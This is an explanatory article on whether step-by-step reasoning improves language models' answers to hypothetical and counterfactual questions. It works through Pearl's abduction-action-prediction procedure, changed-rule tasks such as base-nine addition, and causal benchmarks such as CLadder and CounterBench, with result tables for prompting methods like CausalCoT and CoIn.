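# Does step-by-step reasoning help language models answer hypothetical questions?

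## Hypothetical questions, intermediate reasoning and how the effect is measured

A hypothetical question asks what would follow from a supposed condition, such as what would happen to rents if a city abolished zoning. The question is counterfactual if the condition contradicts known facts or an actual observation, as when a doctor asks how a patient who took the full dose would have fared on half of it. Doctors, courts and engineers ask counterfactual questions when they want to learn from a single case. They can't check the answer by observation, because the supposed events never happened.

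Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one fragment at a time. A model can answer a question straight away or first write out intermediate reasoning, meaning any steps between the question and the final answer. Writing out these steps usually raises accuracy on school mathematics and logic puzzles, but the effect on hypothetical questions is harder to predict. The model has to keep to a supposition that may conflict with its prior knowledge, the facts and habits it absorbed in training, and it may apply the supposition or fail to apply it at each step.

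### Five kinds of test

Researchers use the words "hypothetical" and "counterfactual" for tasks that have little in common. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses eleven datasets, whose hypothetical conditions range from a different number base to imagined changes in a photograph. This section distinguishes five kinds of test.

Some tests change a familiar rule. For example, the model has to add 7 and 5 in base nine, where the answer is written 13 instead of 12. The question contains all the information the model needs and has one right answer, so the main obstacle is the habit of applying the usual rule. Other tests pose a formally specified causal question. The text states what causes what, and how strongly, and the model has to work out what would have happened if one cause had been different, which a patient person could do by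 hand.

Then there are premises that contradict known facts. González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, asked three OpenAI models whether various numbers were divisible by 6, and then asked again on the supposition that the number was divisible by 3. Take 10. It isn't divisible by 3, but if it were, it would be divisible by 6 as well, since it is even. GPT-3.5-turbo was nearly flawless on the plain questions and wrong on more than a quarter of the supposed ones, while GPT-4 kept its error rate low. The logic is trivial in both versions. What changed is that the model had to set aside something it knew. (One might also sympathise with a model that balks here, since no possible world contains a 10 that 3 divides.)

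An open-ended "what if" question, such as what Europe would be like if the Black Death had spared it, has no answer key. People or other models have to grade the replies, so the result depends partly on the graders' preferences. The last kind of question supposes a change to a picture. For example, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and answers in text, gets a photograph of a living room and has to say how dark the room would be if the television were off. The model must first recognize that the television is on, then reason as if it were off.

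### Pearl's three steps

The formal treatment behind much of this research comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its central object is the structural causal model, a set of equations that give the value of each variable from its causes and from factors nobody observed. A very small one will do for now:

score = 50 + 3 × hours + U

A student's exam score depends on Hours, the number of hours she studied, and U, which stands for everything else that affects the score, such as talent, sleep and luck with the questions. One student studied for 5 hours and scored 70. What would she have scored if she had studied for 9?

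Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a procedure in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the unobserved factors from what happened. Since 70 = 50 + 3 × 5 + U, her U is 5.
2. Change the cause. Set hours to 9, whatever the real reasons for her 5 hours were, and leave U alone.
3. Recompute the outcome. 50 + 3 × 9 + 5 = 82.

Without the first step, the sum is 50 + 27 = 77. If U averages zero, that is the average score for students in general after nine hours. It is not the answer for this student, because it leaves out her exam result, which was 5 points higher than expected from her hours alone.

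Another mistake is to treat the hypothetical as new information about what actually happened. Pearl illustrates the difference with an old pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did." Few accept "If Oswald *hadn't* killed Kennedy, someone else *would have*." The first sentence takes Kennedy's death as fixed and supposes we learn that Oswald was innocent. The second is about how events would have unfolded if Oswald had not killed him. Under the first reading, the student's score is neither 82 nor 77. If it turned out that she *did* study for nine hours, her score was still 70, so U must have been −7.

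For linear equations like this one, Pearl (2017) proves in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals* that the counterfactual outcome equals the actual outcome plus the slope times the change in the cause, here 70 + 3 × (9 − 5) = 82. This shortcut doesn't require finding U, because U cancels out. A correct answer therefore needn't show all three steps, which matters when grading a model's working.

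Hypothetical questions about longer causal chains take more steps to answer. *Causal Inference in Statistics*, a textbook by Pearl, Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell, describes a pupil called Joe whose time in an after-school programme affects his exam score both directly and by getting him to do more homework. Homework is a mediator here, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. In standardised units (0 is the average pupil), the equations are homework = 0.5 × programme + U₁ and score = 0.7 × programme + 0.4 × homework + U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are unobserved terms. Joe has 0.5 for the programme, 1 for homework and 1.5 for the exam, so U₁ and U₂ are both 0.75. Had he doubled his homework to 2, he would have scored 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9.

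If his programme time rose to 1.5 instead, his homework would also increase, to 1.5, and his score would be 2.4. A reasoner who changes the programme time but forgets to update the homework gets 2.2, which is plausible but incorrect.

Some tests called "counterfactual" don't need the first step. Yang and colleagues explain their approach with a low-income student who had no tutoring, studied 5 hours a week and scored 78. With tutoring, their functions give 9 hours and a score of 85. But the functions start from only tutoring and income. The calculation doesn't use the observed 5 hours or score of 78, so nothing has to be inferred from them. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) object in *Executable Counterfactuals* that much earlier work tests only whether models can predict the effect of an action, but treats success as evidence of counterfactual reasoning, which is harder.

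One set of tests uses short computer programs, each containing a hidden number. The model sees the code, one input and the resulting output, and has to work out what the output would have been for a different input if the hidden number stayed the same. A paired version discloses the number. For strong models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, accuracy was 25–40% lower when the number was hidden. A test that always discloses the number doesn't measure this drop, because the model never has to infer the number before answering.

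Even a careful reasoner can't get a counterfactual answer from data alone. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that two causal models can predict the same effect for every intervention and still give different answers about a particular case. Suppose U is +5 for half of all students and −5 for the other half. In one model, each student keeps her U whatever she does. In the other, the sign flips past seven hours of study, because the students who do well on little work are the ones who tire. If everyone is made to study for nine hours, both models predict that half the class scores 82 and half scores 72, but they place our student in different halves. A formally specified question states the equations, which settles which model to use, while an open-ended question leaves that choice to whoever answers, which is a large part of why such questions have no single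 right answer.

Written steps may help because the later steps of this procedure depend on results from the earlier ones. A model that writes "U = 5" can read the figure back when it computes the final sum, whereas one that answers directly has to do the inference, the change and the recalculation inside the network before it produces the first word of its answer.

This is only a reason to hope that written steps help. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks on equations of the same form as the student example, outcome = slope × cause + unobserved term. The networks learned to predict the counterfactual outcome without writing intermediate steps, even though they also had to estimate the slope from examples. With the total number of attention heads (the parts that copy information from one place in the text to another) held at eight, networks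 with more layers made smaller errors. So a network can run a short chain of steps internally if its training requires it, and written steps should matter most for longer chains. The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of test. When the difficulty is a premise the model knows to be false, more steps also leave more room for premise drift, in which reasoning starts from the supposed condition and slips back to the real world.

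### What a direct answer is

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to reason step by step before it answers, often just by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step." Developers train reasoning models to write long intermediate reasoning without being prompted to, usually in a separate section before the reply. A direct answer has no written reasoning before it. The gain from reasoning is a model's accuracy with intermediate reasoning minus its accuracy with direct answers on the same questions.

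Measuring the effect of step-by-step reasoning requires keeping the model and the questions the same. On the hidden-number programs that contain a "while" loop, Vashishtha and colleagues report fully correct answers from GPT-4o 4.4% of the time and from o4-mini, a reasoning model, 74.4% of the time. The 70-point difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the two models were trained differently and nobody knows what o4-mini would have scored without its written steps. Changing the questions also makes the effect hard to isolate, as the disclosed and hidden versions of one program show.

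Even with the same model and questions, a direct answer is hard to define, because models often reason when asked not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the supposedly direct condition. They then compared two kinds of direct answer. For a *requested* answer, they told the model to give only the final answer. For a *forced* answer, they wrote the opening of the reply themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens, which is a few words.

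The measured gain depends heavily on which kind of direct answer is the baseline. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 percentage points from chain-of-thought prompting on competition mathematics when compared with requested direct answers, and 16.0 points when compared with forced ones. When asked for direct answers, it had replied at length on 79% of the questions, so most of those answers had room for working. Across 29 smaller models, switching the baseline reversed which of two models gained more in about one in five pairs. Adding five solved questions with bare answers to the prompt also cut the share of long replies on school mathematics from 43.7% to 4.0%.

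None of those questions were hypothetical, and the size of the distortion may well differ for questions that are. There is also reason to expect it to vary with the format of the test. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned off the reasoning mode and had a second model check the replies for visible inference. They found the least in answers to yes-or-no questions, more in answers to multiple-choice questions and the most where the model had to compose its own answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still showed inference in 99.9% of its open-ended replies. A big gain from reasoning on yes-or-no causal questions and a small one on open-ended "what ifs" may therefore partly reflect how much reasoning the direct answers already contained.

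Forcing an answer by beginning the model's reply for it puts the model in a situation it rarely meets, and one of the models that Ariel and colleagues tested answered oddly when they did this. Strict instructions have drawbacks too. When Lei and colleagues insisted on bare answers from five models with reasoning switched off, they got them about 40% of the time, and accuracy on open-ended questions fell by about 15 points. The better baseline depends on the question, since forced answers come closer to measuring what the written steps contribute, while requested answers show what a user gains by asking for steps, given what the model does by default.

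Telling a reasoning model to "think step by step" while its reasoning is on compares reasoning with reasoning plus an instruction. If accuracy doesn't change, the instruction was redundant, but the reasoning may still have helped. Accuracy can even fall. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites a finding that step-by-step prompts made reasoning models worse at tasks from cognitive psychology. Measuring the effect of the reasoning itself requires switching it off. Lei and colleagues include three conditions that separate these effects: reasoning on, reasoning off, and reasoning off with the instruction to think step by step.

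Turning reasoning off means different things for different models. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), Qwen3 had a simple on-off setting and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a reasoning budget of zero, but GPT-5's lowest setting was "minimal" effort, which used few or no reasoning tokens. The setting also affected whether a model answered at all. At minimal effort, GPT-5 declined to answer 75% of the questions in one test, so some of the accuracy that reasoning adds may come from attempting more questions. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning off, so researchers can only ask for a direct answer or force one.

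Reasoning can also lower a model's performance. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of tests on manipulating the characters in a text, reports that one Qwen model, given a single example to follow, did better with its reasoning off than on.

### Percentage points and odds

If a model gets 60 of 100 hypothetical questions right when it answers directly and 75 right when it writes out its steps, its gain is 15 percentage points. This is also a 25% improvement, since 15 is a quarter of 60, so it helps to check which of the two an author means.

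Some studies report an odds ratio instead. Odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Here they are 60/40 = 1.5 without steps and 75/25 = 3 with them, so the odds ratio is 2, although accuracy rose only from 60% to 75%. If the model had started at 90% accuracy, the same odds ratio would have raised its odds from 9 to 18 and its accuracy to about 94.7%, a gain of less than 5 points. Odds ratios are useful for comparing effects at different starting levels, but they don't show how many more questions a model will get right unless the reader also knows its starting accuracy.

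A net gain of 15 points on 100 questions could come from 15 corrected answers, or from 25 corrected answers and 10 that changed from right to wrong. Those 10 show where step-by-step reasoning leads a model to the wrong answer, and finding them requires comparing its answers with and without the reasoning on each question.

### Right, sound and faithful

Accuracy concerns only the final answer. Reasoning is sound, as the term is used here, if its steps follow from the given premises. (Logicians also require the premises to be true, which would rule out most counterfactual questions.) Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the model's answer. A response can easily have one of these properties without the others, as the example of the student with her 5 hours shows.

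A model might write "50 + 3 × 9 = 82" and answer 82. The answer is correct but the reasoning is unsound, because the model left out U and then made an arithmetic error that happened to cancel the omission. Another model might write "50 + 3 × 9 = 77" and answer 77. Its answer is wrong and its reasoning is unsound for this question, but the steps may well be faithful, meaning that they accurately record the method the model used.

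A third model gets the question together with a remark that the teacher guesses 82. It writes out Pearl's three steps correctly and answers 82. If the model answered 77, with steps to match, when the teacher's guess was changed to 77, then the guess rather than the steps produced the first answer, even though that answer was correct and the reasoning sound. We couldn't learn this from the first reply alone.

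Graders can roughly judge the soundness of written reasoning by reading it. Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini score each piece of reasoning from 1 to 5 on whether it went through the three steps in order, and separately on whether it got the computations right. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) got more final answers right than the 7-billion-parameter version on all four sets of programs, but the smaller model scored higher for following the three steps on three of the four. A grader looking for the three steps could mark down a valid shortcut like the one for linear equations, so the scores are a rough measure of soundness, and they don't measure faithfulness.

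To test faithfulness, researchers have to intervene. One common method is to edit the written reasoning, for example by changing "U = 5" to "U = 2", and check whether the final answer changes from 82 to 79. Researchers call this a counterfactual test because it examines what the model would have answered had its reasoning been different, even if the original question was not counterfactual. A paper on "counterfactual reasoning in language models" can therefore be about how models answer hypothetical questions or about how their answers would change under different conditions, such as edited reasoning.

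## Familiar tasks under changed rules: arithmetic in base nine

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM-2 on eleven familiar tasks, each with a rule changed. They wanted to know whether a model that adds well has learned how to add or has mostly memorized the answers to common sums.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" describes a task as a function that turns a question into an answer under some conditions. For example, the function can be addition, the question "27 + 62", and the condition the number base. The answer is then 89 in base ten and 100 in base nine. The method is the same in both bases, except for the point at which you carry. A model that has the general method should score about equally well on both versions if they are equally hard.

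The other tests also change the rules of familiar tasks. The model has to predict the output of programs in an invented language that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, judge chess openings after the knights and bishops have swapped places, work out chord fingerings on a retuned guitar, or name a given note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key. Another test rewrites the premises of logic problems to contradict common sense.

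A model might fail the altered version because it ignored or misread the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question that also has different answers under the two rules. For addition, they asked which number follows a given one. In base nine, 20 comes after 18, because there is no digit 9. Only half of the 200 check questions required a carry, so a model couldn't pass by always carrying. GPT-4 got 90% of them right in base nine, while Claude and PaLM-2 got about half. GPT-4's scores are therefore the most informative, since the weaker models may not have understood base nine.

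### 27 + 62, carry by carry

In base ten, the sum takes two steps.

1. Units: 7 + 2 = 9. Write 9 and carry nothing.
2. Tens: 2 + 6 = 8. Write 8. The answer is 89.

Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, and its columns count units, nines and eighty-ones.

1. Units: 7 + 2 makes nine, which is one nine and no units. Write 0 and carry 1.
2. Nines: 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. Write 0 and carry 1.
3. Eighty-ones: write the carried 1. The answer is 100.

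Converting to base ten confirms this. The number 27 in base nine is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, and 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, which is 100 in base nine.

A model can slip back into base ten in either column. Seven plus two is nine in any base, but a model used to base ten may write down a 9 and move on, which leads to 89. A model that carries correctly from the units but then slips into base ten will write 90. Both errors are detectable from the answer alone, since no base-nine number contains a 9. A model that converts to base ten and doesn't convert back will answer 81, which is a valid base-nine number but the wrong one (it equals 73 in base ten). Writing out the steps lets a model apply the new rule one column at a time, but it can also fail to apply the rule in any column.

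### What the steps did for GPT-4

Wu and colleagues asked most of their questions both with and without chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives the percentage of questions that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered correctly. These scores are too old to be much evidence of what current models can do.

| Task | Changed rule | Ordinary, no prompt | Ordinary, step by step | Changed, no prompt | Changed, step by step |
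|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base nine | 100.0 | 98.2 | 23.4 | 38.6 |
| Two-digit addition | Base eight | 100.0 | 98.2 | 82.3 | 60.2 |
| SET card game | One matching rule inverted | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21.0 | 61.0 |
| Notes of famous tunes | Unusual key | 48.2 | 64.3 | 20.4 | 44.9 |
| Output of programs | Lists count from 1 | 58.4 | 73.5 | 18.6 | 24.8 |
| Legality of chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 73.8 | 87.8 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
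| Objects in a room | Compass directions shuffled | 79.0 | 98.0 | 34.0 | 13.0 |

Step-by-step prompting helped most in SET, where a player completes a set of three cards. Normally, the cards must be all alike or all different in each of colour, shape, shading and number. Under the changed rule, exactly two of the three numbers must match. The prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy under this rule by 40 points and halved the gap between its accuracy on the changed and ordinary games. Writing the steps down may have helped because a player can check the four attributes one by one. But the prompt also raised GPT-4's score on the comprehension check from 74% to 96%, so some of the improvement may have come from understanding the new rule better.

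The step-by-step prompt raised GPT-4's base-nine score by 15 points, but the score was still about 60 points below its base-ten score. With programs, the prompt helped on both versions but more on the ordinary one, so the gap grew from 40 points to 49. A gain from reasoning on altered questions therefore doesn't imply that the reasoning makes the model less dependent on the usual rule. In the altered version of chess, GPT-4 did no better than chance without the prompt and barely better with it, even though it always gave the correct positions of the knights and bishops.

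The shuffled compass is the clearest case of harm. GPT-4 had to list the new directions and place the objects in the same reply. It listed the directions correctly every time, which was easy because the question stated them, but it put all three objects in the right place in only 13 of 100 rooms, about what guessing would achieve. That looks like premise drift, although the scores alone can't show that GPT-4 fell back on the ordinary compass. The prompt also made GPT-4's drawings of upside-down and rotated objects slightly worse.

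The base-eight result is odder, since GPT-4's accuracy fell by 22 points when it was prompted to reason step by step. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the prompt sometimes hurts. It may lead a model to treat an easy task as hard, or the model may have memorised answers without the method and make mistakes when it has to write out the steps. Programmers often use base eight, so memorisation seems a plausible explanation here. PaLM-2's accuracy on ordinary base-ten sums also fell, from 98.7% to 82.2%, when it had to show its working.

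Reasoning may have had a larger effect than these figures suggest. Without the prompt, the addition question asked only that the response end with the result, so a model could still write out its working first.

Showing GPT-4 how to carry was far more effective than telling it to think. One worked example raised its base-eight accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%, and sixteen raised its base-nine accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%, so GPT-4 was evidently able to use the method. Its accuracy was still higher in base ten, at 99.9%, and the improvement was levelling off by the sixteenth example. A single example made GPT-4 worse in bases eleven and sixteen, perhaps because those bases use letters as digits.

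### Reciting, or just a harder task?

Wu and colleagues conclude that models partly recite procedures tied to the usual conditions. Most scores on the altered tasks were still above chance, and models that did well on the ordinary version of a task tended to do well on the altered version, which suggests that some of the skill carries over.

One objection is that the altered tasks may be harder. Base eleven has an extra digit, and sums in base nine are slightly longer on average. A musician asked for a tune in an odd key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. Wu and colleagues concede all of this. I would not put much weight on the gap for the tunes, but difficulty can't explain the gap in arithmetic.

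Without the prompt, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base eight and 23.4% in base nine, although carrying is no easier in base eight. All four models did better in bases eight and sixteen, which are common in computing, than in bases nine and eleven, which are closer to ten but rare.

The altered tasks are rarer than the familiar ones, and Wu and colleagues accept the comparison with the ordinary gap between training and test performance. A critic might therefore call the result trivial, since any system does best on what it has practised most. But rarity is hardly a rival explanation to recitation. A general method of addition would work as well in a rare base as in a common one, and if a model were reciting, we would expect its performance to depend on how often a base appears in text.

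Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but conjecture that they would manage the changed rules given enough time. The best evidence on how people compare with models comes from puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. Suppose the alphabet runs m, q, a, t, z. If "mqa" becomes "mqt", then "qat" becomes "qaz", whereas someone following the usual alphabet out of habit would write "qau". In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), people outscored GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on average for every alphabet, although the models generally passed a comprehension check adapted from the one for base nine.

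In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that language models can solve the scrambled puzzles too. Their models did better when they could run code to help with counting, which suggests that part of the difficulty was keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar alphabet. People got only 51.5% right when the puzzles used letters two places apart, so the human advantage seems to depend on how much work the new rule creates.

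Reciting and reasoning can also be parts of the same calculation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave models a few examples of "off-by-one" addition, such as 4 + 3 = 8 and 3 + 2 = 6, and then a new sum. All the models had some success. An obvious way to solve these sums is to recall the memorised answer to ordinary addition, then add 1 to follow the unfamiliar rule.

### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

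The best model now makes almost no mistakes on scrambled alphabets. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 puzzles each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, solved 99.2% of those with adjacent letters and 97.3% of those with letters two places apart. They didn't test the ordinary alphabet, but GPT-5.4's scores on it could be at most 0.8 and 2.7 points higher, respectively.

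More reasoning appears to have helped. GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the adjacent-letter puzzles at its low reasoning setting, about 10 points fewer than at its high setting. This difference may understate the gain from reasoning, because a model may still reason at a low setting. Other models did much worse. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 solved 58.7% and 29.5%, although it spent the longest on each adjacent-letter puzzle. All the puzzles used the same scrambled alphabet, so scores might differ somewhat with another one.

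The closest recent test to base nine uses base seven. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models with downloadable weights on sums and products of numbers up to ten digits long, with 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-ten addition at least once, but in base-seven multiplication the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of the problems. This comparison overstates the effect of the base because it also changes the operation. Base-seven addition is a better test of the new rule. On three-digit sums, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could follow the rule but not reliably: it was right 8% of the time on the first attempt, but solved 98% of the sums at least once in 32 attempts.

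*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shows the steps that reasoning models write when adding 66 and 50 in base seven. Some work column by column, adding 6 and 5 to get 11 in base ten, then rewriting 11 as one seven and 4 left over. Others convert the numbers to 48 and 35 in base ten, add them to get 83, and convert back to 146. Both methods use base-ten arithmetic where it is valid and then convert the result to base seven, which takes extra steps.

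Those steps add up in long problems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) presents evidence that even reasoning models lose accuracy on easy tasks when the tasks are long enough. Liu and colleagues also cut off each attempt at 10,240 tokens, and base-seven multiplication used 7,391 on average, so some attempts may have failed because they reached the limit.

Smaller models can still lose a lot of accuracy when a rule changes. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Under rules that contradicted what they had learned, the larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller one's from 64.2% to 36.0%.

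Some apparent failures come from ambiguous questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated a well-known experiment in which adding irrelevant details to school mathematics problems sharply reduced accuracy. Without the ambiguous additions, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. This doesn't explain the 2023 results, because the experiment didn't change a rule and a sum in base nine isn't ambiguous. But it is a good reason to check altered questions for ambiguity before attributing failures to the model.

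High scores also need careful interpretation, because a newer model may have been trained on many base-nine sums, which would make the rule less unfamiliar. Wu and colleagues published their questions and the models' replies, and Yang and colleagues reuse bases eight, nine, eleven and sixteen in their own benchmark.

Researchers still disagree about what the improvement means. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes reasoning models as doing "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses earlier critical results, from puzzles tested at Apple, as due to a training quirk that newer models don't share. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably,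 whatever one calls it. GPT-5.4 does very well by that standard on its scrambled alphabet, but a model that needs 32 attempts at a three-digit sum in base seven falls short.

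## Causal questions with a calculable answer

A sum in base nine has one unfamiliar rule, while a formally specified causal question may have eight, and the model has to apply each to the right values in the right order. The answer can be calculated, and a well-chosen subject prevents the model from relying on old habits. Such questions should therefore show whether written steps help with the hypothetical part of the work. They do to some extent, but the test sets have flaws.

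### Questions written by a program

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a program that writes causal questions. It randomly selects a causal graph, a type of question and a set of probabilities, then turns them into a short story that ends in a yes-or-no question (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*). A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The program can compute the answer from the graph and the probabilities. Each of its ten question types is about which things tend to occur together, what an action would bring about, or what would have happened if a case had gone differently.

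Some of these questions take considerable work to answer. Here is a made-up example of one CLadder type. Of the pupils without tutoring, 40% do their homework. Among pupils who skip homework, 30% pass the exam without tutoring and 50% pass with it. Among those who do their homework, 60% pass without tutoring and 70% pass with it. Does tutoring raise the chance of passing if we disregard its effect on homework?

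Homework is the mediator, so we hold it at the level it has without tutoring. Tutoring then adds 20 points for the 60% who skip homework and 10 points for the 40% who do it. Assuming that nothing else affects both homework and passing, the average effect is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points, so the answer is yes.

Other CLadder questions involve no probabilities. In one, a room goes dark if somebody blows out the candle and the candle has wax. The candle has wax, and the question is whether the room would be dark if nobody blew out the candle. The correct answer is no. A companion version replaces blowing out the candle with having a brother, which makes the story absurd but doesn't change the logic.

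*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the names of familiar things with invented words such as Ziklo, Blaf and Trune, although one of its names, Kelp, is a real word. A model may answer a question about smoking from memory and ignore the premises, but it can't rely on memory for whether Blaf causes Trune. The names also vary from question to question, so the model can't learn to associate a particular name with a particular answer.

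CounterBench has 1,200 questions, each with five to nine events, and the right answer is yes for exactly half of them. The simplest questions suppose that one event didn't happen. Others remove two events at once, make a second supposition on top of the first, add an observation, or include a common cause of the supposed event and the outcome. Two doctoral students who knew causal inference answered 200 of the questions in four hours and averaged 97.75%.

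### Would Wrox occur?

One CounterBench question describes a world with nine events. Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. The *absence* of Druk causes Plog, and Plog causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb, which causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. Would Wrox occur if neither Nuv nor Splee did?

Each event either happens (1) or doesn't (0), and each causal statement is a small equation.

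1. Set Nuv and Splee to 0, as the question supposes.
2. Blen and Druk depend only on Nuv, so both are 0.
3. Plog happens when Druk doesn't, so Plog is 1.
4. Skrim follows Plog, so Skrim is 1.
5. Zimb is "Skrim or Druk", which is 1 or 0, so Zimb is 1.
6. Yurd follows Zimb and Wrox follows Yurd. Both are 1, and the answer is yes.

Wrox would also occur if Nuv *did* happen, because Druk would then cause Zimb directly. Similarly, a hospital with a backup generator keeps its lights on when the mains fail. A reader who assumes that removing a cause removes its effects will answer no.

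The calculation runs forward from start to finish and requires no inference from what actually happened, so the first of Pearl's three steps is unnecessary. Vashishtha and colleagues object to CounterBench on these grounds. The objection may also apply to its questions with an added observation, because in the sample that Chen and colleagues print, the observation only gives the value of one more event.

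### CausalCoT

Jin and colleagues published a prompting method along with CLadder. CausalCoT takes the model through six steps:

1. Extract the causal graph.
2. Determine what type of question it is.
3. Write the question in formal notation.
4. Gather the data that the question provides.
5. Use causal inference to work out which expression would answer the question.
6. Calculate its value.

Chen and colleagues reproduce a CausalCoT reply to the Wrox question. The reply correctly lists all nine arrows, classifies the question, puts it into notation and records that Nuv and Splee are 0. The fifth step, however, omits the "not" and states that without Druk there is no Plog. The rest of the reasoning follows logically from this error and leads to the wrong answer.

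The first step makes this mistake easy because an arrow from Druk to Plog shows only that Druk affects Plog, not whether it causes or prevents it. The model has to go back to the original wording to find out which. Chen and colleagues sorted CausalCoT's errors and found that 86% were inference errors, in which the model had the right causal relations but derived the wrong outcome. Another 12% came from misread relations, and in the remaining 2% the model computed the right value and then contradicted it.

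The table gives the percentage of CounterBench questions that each model answered correctly. The standard prompt has no instructions on how to reason, and the sample reply to it is just "No". CoIn is Chen and colleagues' own method.

| Model | Standard prompt | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Babbage-002) | 49.6 | 9.8 | 45.8 |
| GPT-3 (Davinci-002) | 51.9 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.6 | 49.1 | 58.9 |
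| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 59.8 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6 | 59.0 | 89.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.8 | 64.2 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 50.4 | 64.8 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 |

With the standard prompt, eight of the ten models scored within three points of chance. For four of the five question types, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question of that type.

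Chen and colleagues conclude that CausalCoT brought most models little or no improvement, but in their results six of the ten models gained more than 7 points. GPT-4o gained 23, which took it about halfway from guessing to a perfect score. Only the three oldest models got worse. Babbage-002 fell to 9.8% because most of its replies were blank, repeated the question or otherwise didn't answer yes or no.

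Claude 3.5 Haiku's gain of 24 points is harder to interpret. Its score of 39.8% on the standard prompts is well below the 50% expected from guessing, and Chen and colleagues count an unclear reply as wrong. Haiku may have failed to give a usable answer to many of those prompts, in which case part of its gain came from giving usable answers more often.

### CoIn

CoIn, short for Counterfactual Inference, keeps Pearl's three steps, puts a reading stage before them and adds a check at the end.

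1. *Extraction*: list the arrows and the values that the question states, and assume nothing else.
2. *Abduction*: work backwards from any observed event to what must have been true for it to happen.
3. *Intervention*: replace the equation for the supposed event with the supposed value.
4. *Forward inference*: compute the remaining events until the target has a value.
5. *Back-tracking*: recalculate each event from its equation and compare the result with the value on record. A mismatch means that an earlier step went wrong.

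In the fourth stage, the model keeps a list of events with known values. It picks an unknown event at random and looks for a relation that determines its value from the known ones. If it finds one, it adds the new value to the list, and it stops if the event is the target. Otherwise it picks another event. If it picked Yurd first in the Wrox question, Zimb's value would still be unknown, so it would have to start with another event. A model that follows this procedure correctly never computes an event before its causes.

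With CoIn, the model answers the Wrox question correctly. Before calculating anything, it writes an equation for each event, including "not Druk" for Plog and "Skrim or Druk" for Zimb. These equations include the word that CausalCoT lost, so the model has it when it needs it. The reply contains no backtracking, so the final check can't have corrected the answer.

Unlike a plain step-by-step prompt, CoIn's prompt specifies what the model should write down and in what order. It also includes several worked examples. Chen and colleagues don't compare CoIn with "Let's think step by step" or with the worked examples alone, so we don't know how much the algorithm contributes. Examples alone can help a lot, as GPT-4's sums in base eight showed, and they don't have to be perfect. In one of CoIn's examples, Pexu causes Kraz and Hwax requires Pexu without Kraz, yet Hwax occurs, which those rules make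 impossible.

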